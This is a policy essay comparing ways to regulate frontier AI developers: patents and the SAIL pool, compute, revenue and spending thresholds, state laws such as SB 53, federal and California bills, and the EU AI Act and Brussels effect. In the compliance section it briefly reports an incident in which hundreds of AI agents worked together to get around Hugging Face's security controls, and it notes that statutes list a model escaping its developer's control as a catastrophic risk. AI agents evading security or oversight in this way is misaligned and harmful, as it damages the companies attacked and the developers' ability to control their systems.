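| Government use | The US federal government | Patent owners | At once, with payment later | No known case |
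| Secrecy orders | Patent offices, for national security | Applicants | Before publication | Unclear |
| Refusal of patents | Patent offices, courts and legislatures | Applicants | Years, though one ruling can affect all later cases | Yes, but not for safety reasons |

Only the owner of a patent can use it to stop others from using the invention. When a government compels a licence, uses an invention itself or refuses a patent, it makes the invention easier to use. That may help a government weaken dominant firms, but it does not help stop a dangerous technique from spreading.

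A patent owner can attach almost any lawful condition to a licence. Calvin and Leung give the example of a company refusing, on moral grounds, to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. In practice, companies have mostly used conditions to protect themselves. Facebook tried to add a term to React, its free programming tool, that would have ended the licence of any user who sued it over patents, but dropped the idea after developers objected. OpenMDW, an open licence for AI models, has a similar clause, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The penalty is mild because people who sue lose only their own licence and can still bring the case, as explained in *For Approval*, an August 2026 message to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review list. A safety condition would be equally weak unless the developer badly needed what the licence covered.

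A patent pool, in which several owners license their patents to one another, could offer developers more and therefore require more of them. In 2020, Calvin and Leung proposed that AI companies form a pool open only to companies that followed shared ethical standards. They warned that competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone may break antitrust law.

Six years later, in April 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which resembles a pool but has a different purpose. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* identifies it as the first organisation devoted to clearing patent rights for foundation models. Members may use one another's patents to train and run these models, but the licence does not cover hardware, user applications or models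 for one specific domain. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide and royalty-free, with a membership fee of $25,000 a year.

Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reports that IBM supplies about 60% of the qualifying patents in the SAIL patent pool, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic only 0.3%. Anthropic gains access to a large portfolio while contributing very little. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined by mid-April, nor had any Chinese company. SAIL had not ruled out Chinese members, although it excludes organisations on certain US government restricted lists. The government could therefore keep a company out of SAIL by adding it to one of those lists, which is the closest thing in AI to government control over access to a patent pool.

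Neither Scherer nor CMS reports any safety condition among SAIL's terms, and a pool that any member can leave could not impose a costly one. Suppose membership saves a developer $5 million a year in patent disputes. The developer might accept a safety rule that costs it $1 million, but it would leave over a rule that costs $50 million, and the companies that most need restraining would probably leave first.

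Standard-essential patents would be harder to avoid, because they cover inventions that a product must use to comply with a technical standard, such as those that let any phone connect to a 4G network. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, traces patent pools from sewing machines in the nineteenth century to video compression and mobile networks. AI has no comparable standard, because a model can work without sharing a design with its rivals. CMS points out that the European bodies writing standards to support the EU's AI Act have rules on intellectual property, so essential patents could appear there in time. I don't expect such patents to help a regulator much.

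Owners of patents on technology that a standard requires usually promise to license them to everyone on fair terms, which removes their power to exclude others. If a safety standard required a patented testing method, complying with the standard would also become more expensive.

Compulsory licences and government use both override a patent owner's right to refuse permission. Under a compulsory licence, a government makes the owner let others use an invention for a fee. For example, a competition authority could order Google to license a training method to smaller rivals. The rivals could then use what the patent describes, but they would not receive Google's model weights, data or engineering skill. They would gain even less from an order against OpenAI or Anthropic.

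The US federal government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 court decision under which the owner cannot make the government stop and can only claim payment at a market rate. This power could be valuable to a military that wants to build its own AI systems, but it does not limit what anyone else builds or entitle the government to trade secrets.

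Secrecy orders are the government's only patent power that restricts the spread of information. American and British law allows patent offices to block the publication and award of a patent that could harm national security. In 2018 such orders covered 5,792 US applications, more than at any time since the Cold War, although it is unclear from this total how many concerned AI. An order could keep a dangerous method out of a public database, but only if the inventor applies for a patent, and xAI and DeepSeek filed no AI applications in 2025. If patent offices used these orders widely, other developers would have another reason not to apply.

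Patent offices often refuse AI patents, but this does not obviously slow development. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court made it easier to reject software patents as "abstract ideas". Google, Amazon and Facebook had asked the court to restrict such patents, even though all three owned many. Calvin and Leung report that in the following years examiners initially rejected more than 90% of AI-related applications. Investment in AI grew enormously over the same period, so companies evidently did not need secure patents to build AI. A refusal also leaves everyone free to use the invention, and developers who expect one may keep their next method secret.

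### The case for using patents anyway

Patents have some advantages over most regulation. Independent invention is not a defense to infringement, so one broad patent could bind developers that had never heard of its owner. The owner also pays for enforcement, and the government does not need to create an agency.

A government would have the most leverage if it owned the patents itself. It could buy a portfolio from a company such as IBM, license it cheaply to developers that met certain safety conditions, and sue those that did not. Calvin and Leung observe that "patent trolls", firms that own patents but make no products, cannot be countersued for infringement. A government that sold no AI products would be in much the same position, so developers would find it difficult to retaliate. China's government already controls some of the largest holders, including State Grid and the Chinese Academy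 of Sciences.

Using patents to steer AI development would require a patent that would survive a court challenge, that developers could not design around, and that applied wherever they trained or sold their models. Few AI patents are likely to meet all three conditions. Courts are more likely to invalidate broad patents since the US Supreme Court's *Alice* decision, developers can more easily avoid narrow ones, and most patents apply in only one country. A lawsuit can also take years, long enough for a newcomer such as xAI to reach the frontier.

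IBM received more AI patents than anyone else between 2010 and 2023, but this did not stop OpenAI, which had barely begun to file, from taking the technical lead. IBM may have chosen not to sue, so patents might still be able to block a frontier developer. The founders of SAIL evidently considered patent disputes enough of a threat to spend a year preparing for them. Still, a regulator would be relying on a power that nobody has yet used successfully against a leading AI developer. As a target for regulation, patents are weak on Fewness, because ownership is scattered, and on Irreplaceability, because developers can usually find another method.

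Patents are more useful to regulators for tracking AI development than for steering it. They are public and dated, and they name their owners and inventors, which is more than most AI companies disclose voluntarily. They can also show a change of direction across an industry. Patent families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025, according to WIPO. Axios reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, now account for 15% of AI patents, up from 7% in IFI Claims' previous analysis. Nvidia leads in agents with 128 US applications, against Microsoft's 112 and Google's 91, according to Digital Science, so regulators may need to consider it as more than a chip designer.

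Patent records are most useful for finding companies that apply AI in other industries. Car makers and their suppliers are 5% of the manufacturers in Santarlasci and colleagues' data but hold 16% of the manufacturers' patents, probably because of work on self-driving vehicles. WIPO's list includes two Chinese electricity companies and Bosch, a German engineering group. A transport or energy regulator could use such records to decide whom to question about AI in cars and power grids. The same list is a poor guide to frontier developers, because its top 25 includes Sony and State Grid but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

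## How do laws single out the largest developers?

A law aimed at the leading AI developers needs a better way to identify them than patent records, which would pick out Sony before OpenAI. Model-based regulation applies to AI models with a certain feature, usually the amount of computing used to train them. Use-based regulation applies to certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, no matter who built the system. Entity-based regulation applies to companies with a certain feature, such as a large research budget, and covers their conduct as a whole.

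Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for basing a law's coverage on characteristics of the company. They would keep some rules on models and uses, but give those rules a smaller role in regulating frontier AI. Ball now works at OpenAI, which any such law would cover, but he joined after writing the paper.

### Why not just count compute?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required safety plans from anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's carelessness led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the threshold would gradually come to cover ordinary models. Legislators then limited the bill to models whose training compute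 had also cost at least $100 million.

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that performs better when it uses more compute per answer. It beat every other frontier model at mathematics and programming. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models at programming, though its training compute almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute had therefore become a worse guide to what a model could do.

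Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for post-training, 0.7 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 0.5 × 10^25 on runs that crashed and had to be restarted. Pre-training and post-training total 9 × 10^25, which is under a 10^26 threshold. Including the other two brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, and the law applies. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial data, while the American definitions mention training runs and later modifications without settling the point. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers near a threshold to choose whichever method keeps them below it. Regulators would then have to audit training runs, which would place some burden on both sides and do little for safety.

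They also ask whether the law should cover a new model trained below the threshold if its developer used a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Legislators could decide either way, but they would have to specify their choice in the statute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if laws instead regulated any model that shows a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them. Some risks also arise only when models are used together. For example, a developer might own a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model that knows a lot about them.

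These arguments show that compute is a poor measure of ability, but not that it is useless. A regulator can check a compute figure against chips and electricity bills, whereas a research budget depends partly on how a company classifies its spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that a law could use compute to identify the company and then regulate everything the company does, which they call a sensible intermediate step.

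Use-based rules can be too broad. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill's definitions were so broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Business users are also badly placed to deal with dangers that arise in training, since a bank, for example, can't easily tell if a model has learned to deceive its customers.

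Rules on how AI is used cover harms that rules on developers don't, such as those caused by a hospital carelessly relying on a model's advice. But rules on use bind everyone who uses AI in the regulated way, so they hardly count as targeted regulation.

### A billion-dollar line

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, developing broad AI models meant to match or surpass human abilities across many tasks. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The low end of that range matches the five American developers with the most computing power in Epoch AI's count.

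Legislators understand spending thresholds better than training methods. A high threshold spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few engineers concentrate on a few companies. The law would not need to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust old ones. Instead, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

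They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail. AI systems are more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them and the developer has to keep responding.

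A developer could try to avoid a $1 billion threshold by splitting its research spending among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be conspicuous with so few candidates. These are good answers to splitting, but weaker ones to relabelling research as other spending. Suppose a developer spends $1.1 billion, of which $150 million pays engineers who make its models cheaper to run. If it classifies them as product staff, its research spending falls to $950 million, and an accountant could defend the choice.

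A broad definition of AI spending would make it harder for companies to avoid a threshold by relabelling costs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, counts everything a company spends on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company records it. The bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is under the control of, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, which looks like a drafting error. Relabelling matters only for companies near the spending threshold, and the largest developers are far above it.

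Ball and Ramakrishnan expect spending thresholds to need updating too, but less often than compute thresholds, because companies change more slowly than models. However, by Korinek and Vipra's figures, spending on computing for leading models was growing about threefold a year. A company whose research budget grew at that rate would go from $100 million to $1 billion in a little over two years. Unless lawmakers raised the threshold regularly, the law would soon cover many more than ten firms.

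The most serious objection is that a small team may have a dangerous model. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law that covered only the largest developers would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they "do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend money on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They also argue that the most advanced systems would still pose risks of their own. That seems right, but it makes an entity-based law one part of a policy, and its importance depends on how quickly the cost of developing dangerous abilities falls.

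### The laws already passed

Three American states and the European Union have enacted rules for frontier models. Their tests combine models and companies in different ways.

| Law | Who bears the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents, summarise risks from internal use |
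| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (signed in July 2026) | Large frontier developers, on the model of the other two states | Similar, plus independent audits |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and of others that the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights |

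California's law focuses on catastrophic risk. The statutory text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

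Some duties in SB 53, such as publishing a transparency report on each new frontier model, apply to everyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces this broader coverage to the veto of SB 1047, when Newsom complained that the bill did nothing about small developers. The change does little to address his complaint, since few small developers can afford a training run of that size. The legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may eventually need separate legislation.

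Developers that also pass the revenue test must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and respond to catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. According to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. ZwillGen, a law firm, writes that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, and that a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

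A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it chooses what to put in it. A company that breaks a strict promise can therefore face a penalty it could have avoided by making a weaker one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments. It adds that the law does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

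The first version of New York's bill, which the New York State Senate published, applied to models that needed more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered any model distilled from a covered one. The final terms, which Governor Kathy Hochul settled, brought the law much closer to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". New York sets a single 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

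The main new requirement in Illinois is an independent audit. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires one, and thinks the three state laws were deliberately coordinated. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that they could amount to a national standard in practice, although the federal government may challenge or override them.

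The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The developer in the first section, whose training run used about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the EU's threshold and below California's. A model above the EU's threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. There is no revenue test, so a small company with one large model has the same duties as Google. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

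The AI Act also has many rules for specific uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, that apply to companies of every size. Only its rules on the largest models are targeted regulation.

### Compliance so far

Evidence on whether developers obey these laws is limited, and the best of it concerns incident reports in California. The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, states that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Those incidents include an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get around security controls. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from developers' voluntary disclosures.

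The uncertainty comes partly from the wording of SB 53, which treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that break into another company's computers may be out of control without injuring anyone. A developer could therefore comply with the law without telling the state about the kind of event legislators most wanted reported.

Bauer-Kahan's office, which is arguing for a stronger law, mentions no fines under the current one. This could mean that developers are taking the law seriously, the state is not looking for violations, or the duties are too easy to meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims. In November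 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, the report still listed basic choices California had yet to make, including which companies to cover and how much detail to expect in a framework. Enforcement will be difficult until the state makes these choices.

### The bills that would go further

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a federal system. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the sponsors who introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

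Its tests combine compute, revenue and spending. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, including affiliates. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The $1 billion spending threshold is lower than it seems when compared with Ball and Ramakrishnan's, because a company can reach it by spending $334 million a year for three years.

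Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish reports on its models and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to register, to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time. This organisation would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, so it could find a safety framework too weak even if the company had followed it.

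If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. A developer that defied the order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Fines for other breaches could reach $1 million per violation per day, far more than California's penalty if the breaches continued for long.

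Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if dangerous abilities came to need less compute. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers, a provision aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defends its narrow reach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, saying that it focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares smaller innovators.

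A California bill would move in the other direction. AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would strengthen SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which endorses the bill, reports that it would lower the model threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure. The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. These companies would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside them. Developers would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release. The deadline for reporting an incident would fall to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

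SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day, would try to slow AI development itself. It would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They describe two main limits, both of which would begin on 1 April 2027.

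The bill would cap the share of a developer's computing that it could use for frontier research, but it leaves the percentage blank for now. Suppose a developer has the equivalent of one million H100 chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. To meet a 40% cap, it could move 200,000 of those to other work, such as serving customers. Or it could leave its research unchanged and buy another 500,000 chips for its customers, because 600,000 is 40% of 1.5 million. The cap would therefore slow a company much more if it couldn't get more chips.

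A developer would also have to wait before using a new model in its own frontier research. During the delay, it could sell the model to customers and use it for safety work. The length of the delay is also left blank. The delay is meant to stop a developer from using each model to build a better one faster than anyone else can check what is happening. Lifland and colleagues worry that both limits exempt models below 10^25 FLOP, because a new small model may already be better than an older large one. They also point out that start-ups could use the new model for AI research without delay and pass the results back to the developer. Independent checks on the developers' computing reports would not begin until October 2028.

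These are still proposals. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, which would leave lawmakers less than three months to pass SB 27 before its limits are due to start.

### Three developers and seven tests

Three invented companies show how much depends on the choice of test. Assume that all of them operate in California and sell in Europe.

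The giant has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It takes in $40 billion a year and spends $15 billion on frontier research. The start-up is two years old and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Investors have given it billions, but it has earned $40 million in total. It spent $300 million on research in its first year and $1.2 billion in its second. The small team has 12 people. It took an open-weight model that another company had trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent $2 million training it with a further 10^23 FLOP to make it better at virology.

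| Test | Giant | Start-up | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Full duties | Lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million | Not covered |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law | Full duties | Escapes the main duties | Not covered |
| EU AI Act (law) | Covered | Covered | Not covered for systemic risk |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Highest tier | Lowest tier, because its revenue is below $50 million | Not covered |
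| AB 1 (bill) | Full duties | Full duties | Possibly lighter duties |
| SB 27 (bill) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The row for New York and Illinois assumes that both states use California's revenue line.

The giant meets every test. The start-up has a frontier model and a billion-dollar research budget, but it avoids the strictest duties in current American law because it sells almost nothing. Revenue shows which developers can afford lawyers and auditors, but spending is a better sign of which ones might build something dangerous. The start-up could still avoid SB 27 by shifting $250 million of its research to models below 10^25 FLOP, reducing its counted spending to $950 million.

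The small team's case shows how these laws treat open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For this model, that threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times what the team used. The company that trained the original model keeps its duties, but it can't recall the weights. AB 1's effect is harder to predict. Under SB 53, a model's total computing includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If AB 1 does the same with a lower threshold, the state could argue that the team has trained a frontier model, and the team could reply that somebody else did nearly all of the training.

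A small improvement in virology might matter a great deal, so the team's model could be the most dangerous of the three. None of the seven tests would reliably bring it to a regulator's attention.

### Lessons from banks and digital platforms

Governments have singled out companies by size before. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began publishing a yearly list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. They measure each large bank's share of the total for all such banks in five areas: size, links with other banks, difficulty of replacement, complexity, and cross-border business. The score is roughly the average of the five shares, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 2% of the total in every area scores 200. Banks that score at least 130 go on the list and have to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. Supervisors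 can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores lower.

Because the score depends on shares, the list doesn't grow just because the whole industry does, as it can under a compute or spending threshold. An AI law could copy the idea by covering any developer with more than, say, 5% of the computing used to train frontier models. This rule would suit a regulator worried about dominance better than one worried about catastrophe, since ten developers that all doubled their models' dangerous abilities would keep the same shares.

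American banking law also shows that a firm below a fixed size threshold can raise fears of wider failures. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected all of its deposits for fear that other banks would fail too. Regulators had the power to apply tougher rules to banks of that size but had used it sparingly.

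Companies can also shrink to escape a list. American regulators listed the lender GE Capital in 2013, and it left the list in 2016 after selling most of its business. This was arguably a success for financial regulators. An AI developer might respond to being listed by giving up dangerous research, or by moving it to a company the law does not cover.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, has a more flexible design. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets all of these conditions:

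- It has had annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year.
- It offers the same core service, such as a search engine or app store, in at least three member states.
- The service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company that crosses the size thresholds must notify the European Commission, but can argue that it isn't a gatekeeper. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds. It did this in 2024 for Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few monthly users but about eleven times the required number of business users. The law forbids companies to divide up their services to stay below the thresholds. Critics expect AI developers with large research budgets to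 use the same tactic.

By May 2024 the Commission had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. All but Booking also develop AI models, but the law regulates them for their platforms, so a frontier developer without a large platform could fall outside it. The requirement for three years of high user numbers would also suit AI poorly, because a company can reach the frontier in less time.

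Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act was slow even though the law targets only a few rich, well-known companies. It began to apply in May 2023, and the first fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, came in April 2025. At that pace, California would issue its first penalty under SB 53 near the end of 2027.

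## How can rules on a few firms reach everyone else?

American and European laws on frontier AI put their main duties on a handful of developers. Most people and businesses that use AI have no such duties, and many are in countries with no comparable law. A rule on those developers can still affect everyone else if a developer sells the same compliant model everywhere, passes the rule on in its contracts, or sets an example that others copy. A government can also cut off supplies that nobody else can provide.

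### One model for every market

The law professor Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. A company that wants European customers has to obey European rules. If making two versions of its product costs too much, it sells the European version everywhere. Summaries in the Revue Européenne du Droit and the Network Law Review give these conditions:

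- The jurisdiction has a large consumer market.
- It has institutions capable of writing and enforcing good rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
- The product is hard to divide, so the company can't cheaply run one production line for Europe and another for everyone else.

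Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft of the EU's AI Act. In their model a company makes two decisions. It stays in the EU if it can still make a profit there after paying for compliance. It then sells the compliant product elsewhere if:

extra running costs + profit lost to less restricted products < cost of keeping a separate version

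Suppose a developer would earn $600 million a year in the EU before compliance costs. Testing and documenting its model costs $100 million, and monitoring European users costs $20 million. It stays in the EU because it still makes $480 million. Monitoring everyone else would cost another $40 million, and the stricter model would reduce profit outside Europe by $60 million, so complying everywhere costs an extra $100 million. A separate, looser model would cost $150 million a year to train, test and maintain. The developer therefore saves $50 million by selling the European version worldwide. The $100 million for testing and documentation doesn't affect the choice between one version and two, because the developer pays it either way.

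If the rule instead requires only a filter that the developer can switch on for European users, keeping the filter separate might cost $5 million a year, and the rest of the world would get the unfiltered model. Separation is expensive when the versions have to differ from an early stage of development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A rule about what goes into pre-training would force an early fork, while a rule requiring labels on AI-generated pictures would not. Safety tests should spread especially well, because a developer that finds out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon knows this for every country where it sells the model. It may still choose to act on the result only where the law requires it.

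Market concentration also helps rules spread. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a few large companies can more easily coordinate on a single standard, so that none loses customers by being stricter than the others. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied worldwide.

They expected the AI Act to change products abroad in some areas, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, but not in credit scoring or government services, where suppliers tend to be local. They thought the effect would be weaker in China than in the United States, because China's leading technology companies mostly sell at home and those that sell abroad often already have separate products.

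The best evidence for the theory comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the right both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI developers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French developer, refers to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against the AI Act's influence, because privacy policies are unlikely to cover rules about testing models and protecting their weights.

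There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the Brussels effect is passive because it relies on companies wanting European customers. The United States and China, meanwhile, are competing through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want models of their own. Delays to EU rules may also weaken the effect, since a company that expects a rule to be delayed has less reason to redesign a global product around it. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (January 2026) warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. The EU has since revised several of the AI Act's application dates, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

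### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

Companies may also respond to a strict rule by keeping a product out of the market. The think tank CEPA reported that Google, Apple and Meta delayed AI products in Europe in 2024 and blamed its privacy, competition and AI laws. Many European policymakers suspected the companies of delaying the products to make a political point.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU received 11% of them later than the United States or not at all, and the UK 7%. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days late, although European programmers could use the model through the API from the start.

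GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found across the two markets to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since the GDPR applies to businesses of every size, most of these delays did not result from targeted regulation.

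Apple's new Siri assistant is a clearer case of a targeted law keeping a product out. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that European iPhones and iPads would not get the assistant that autumn, but European Macs would. The Digital Markets Act covers Apple's phone and tablet systems but not its Mac system, so the split closely matches the law's scope.

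Apple and the European Commission disagree about who is to blame. Apple says the law would force it to give rival assistants nearly unlimited access to people's devices. It proposed an intermediary program, phased in over 18 months, that would give rivals the same features more safely, but the Commission refused. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards. Whoever is right, Apple has chosen to sell different products in different markets, which is the opposite of a Brussels effect.

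These cases don't suggest that developers are abandoning Europe. GovAI found that delays had become less common, and that the companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. Some newer restrictions have nothing to do with European law. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, three months after selected partners did. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

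### Terms passed down to customers

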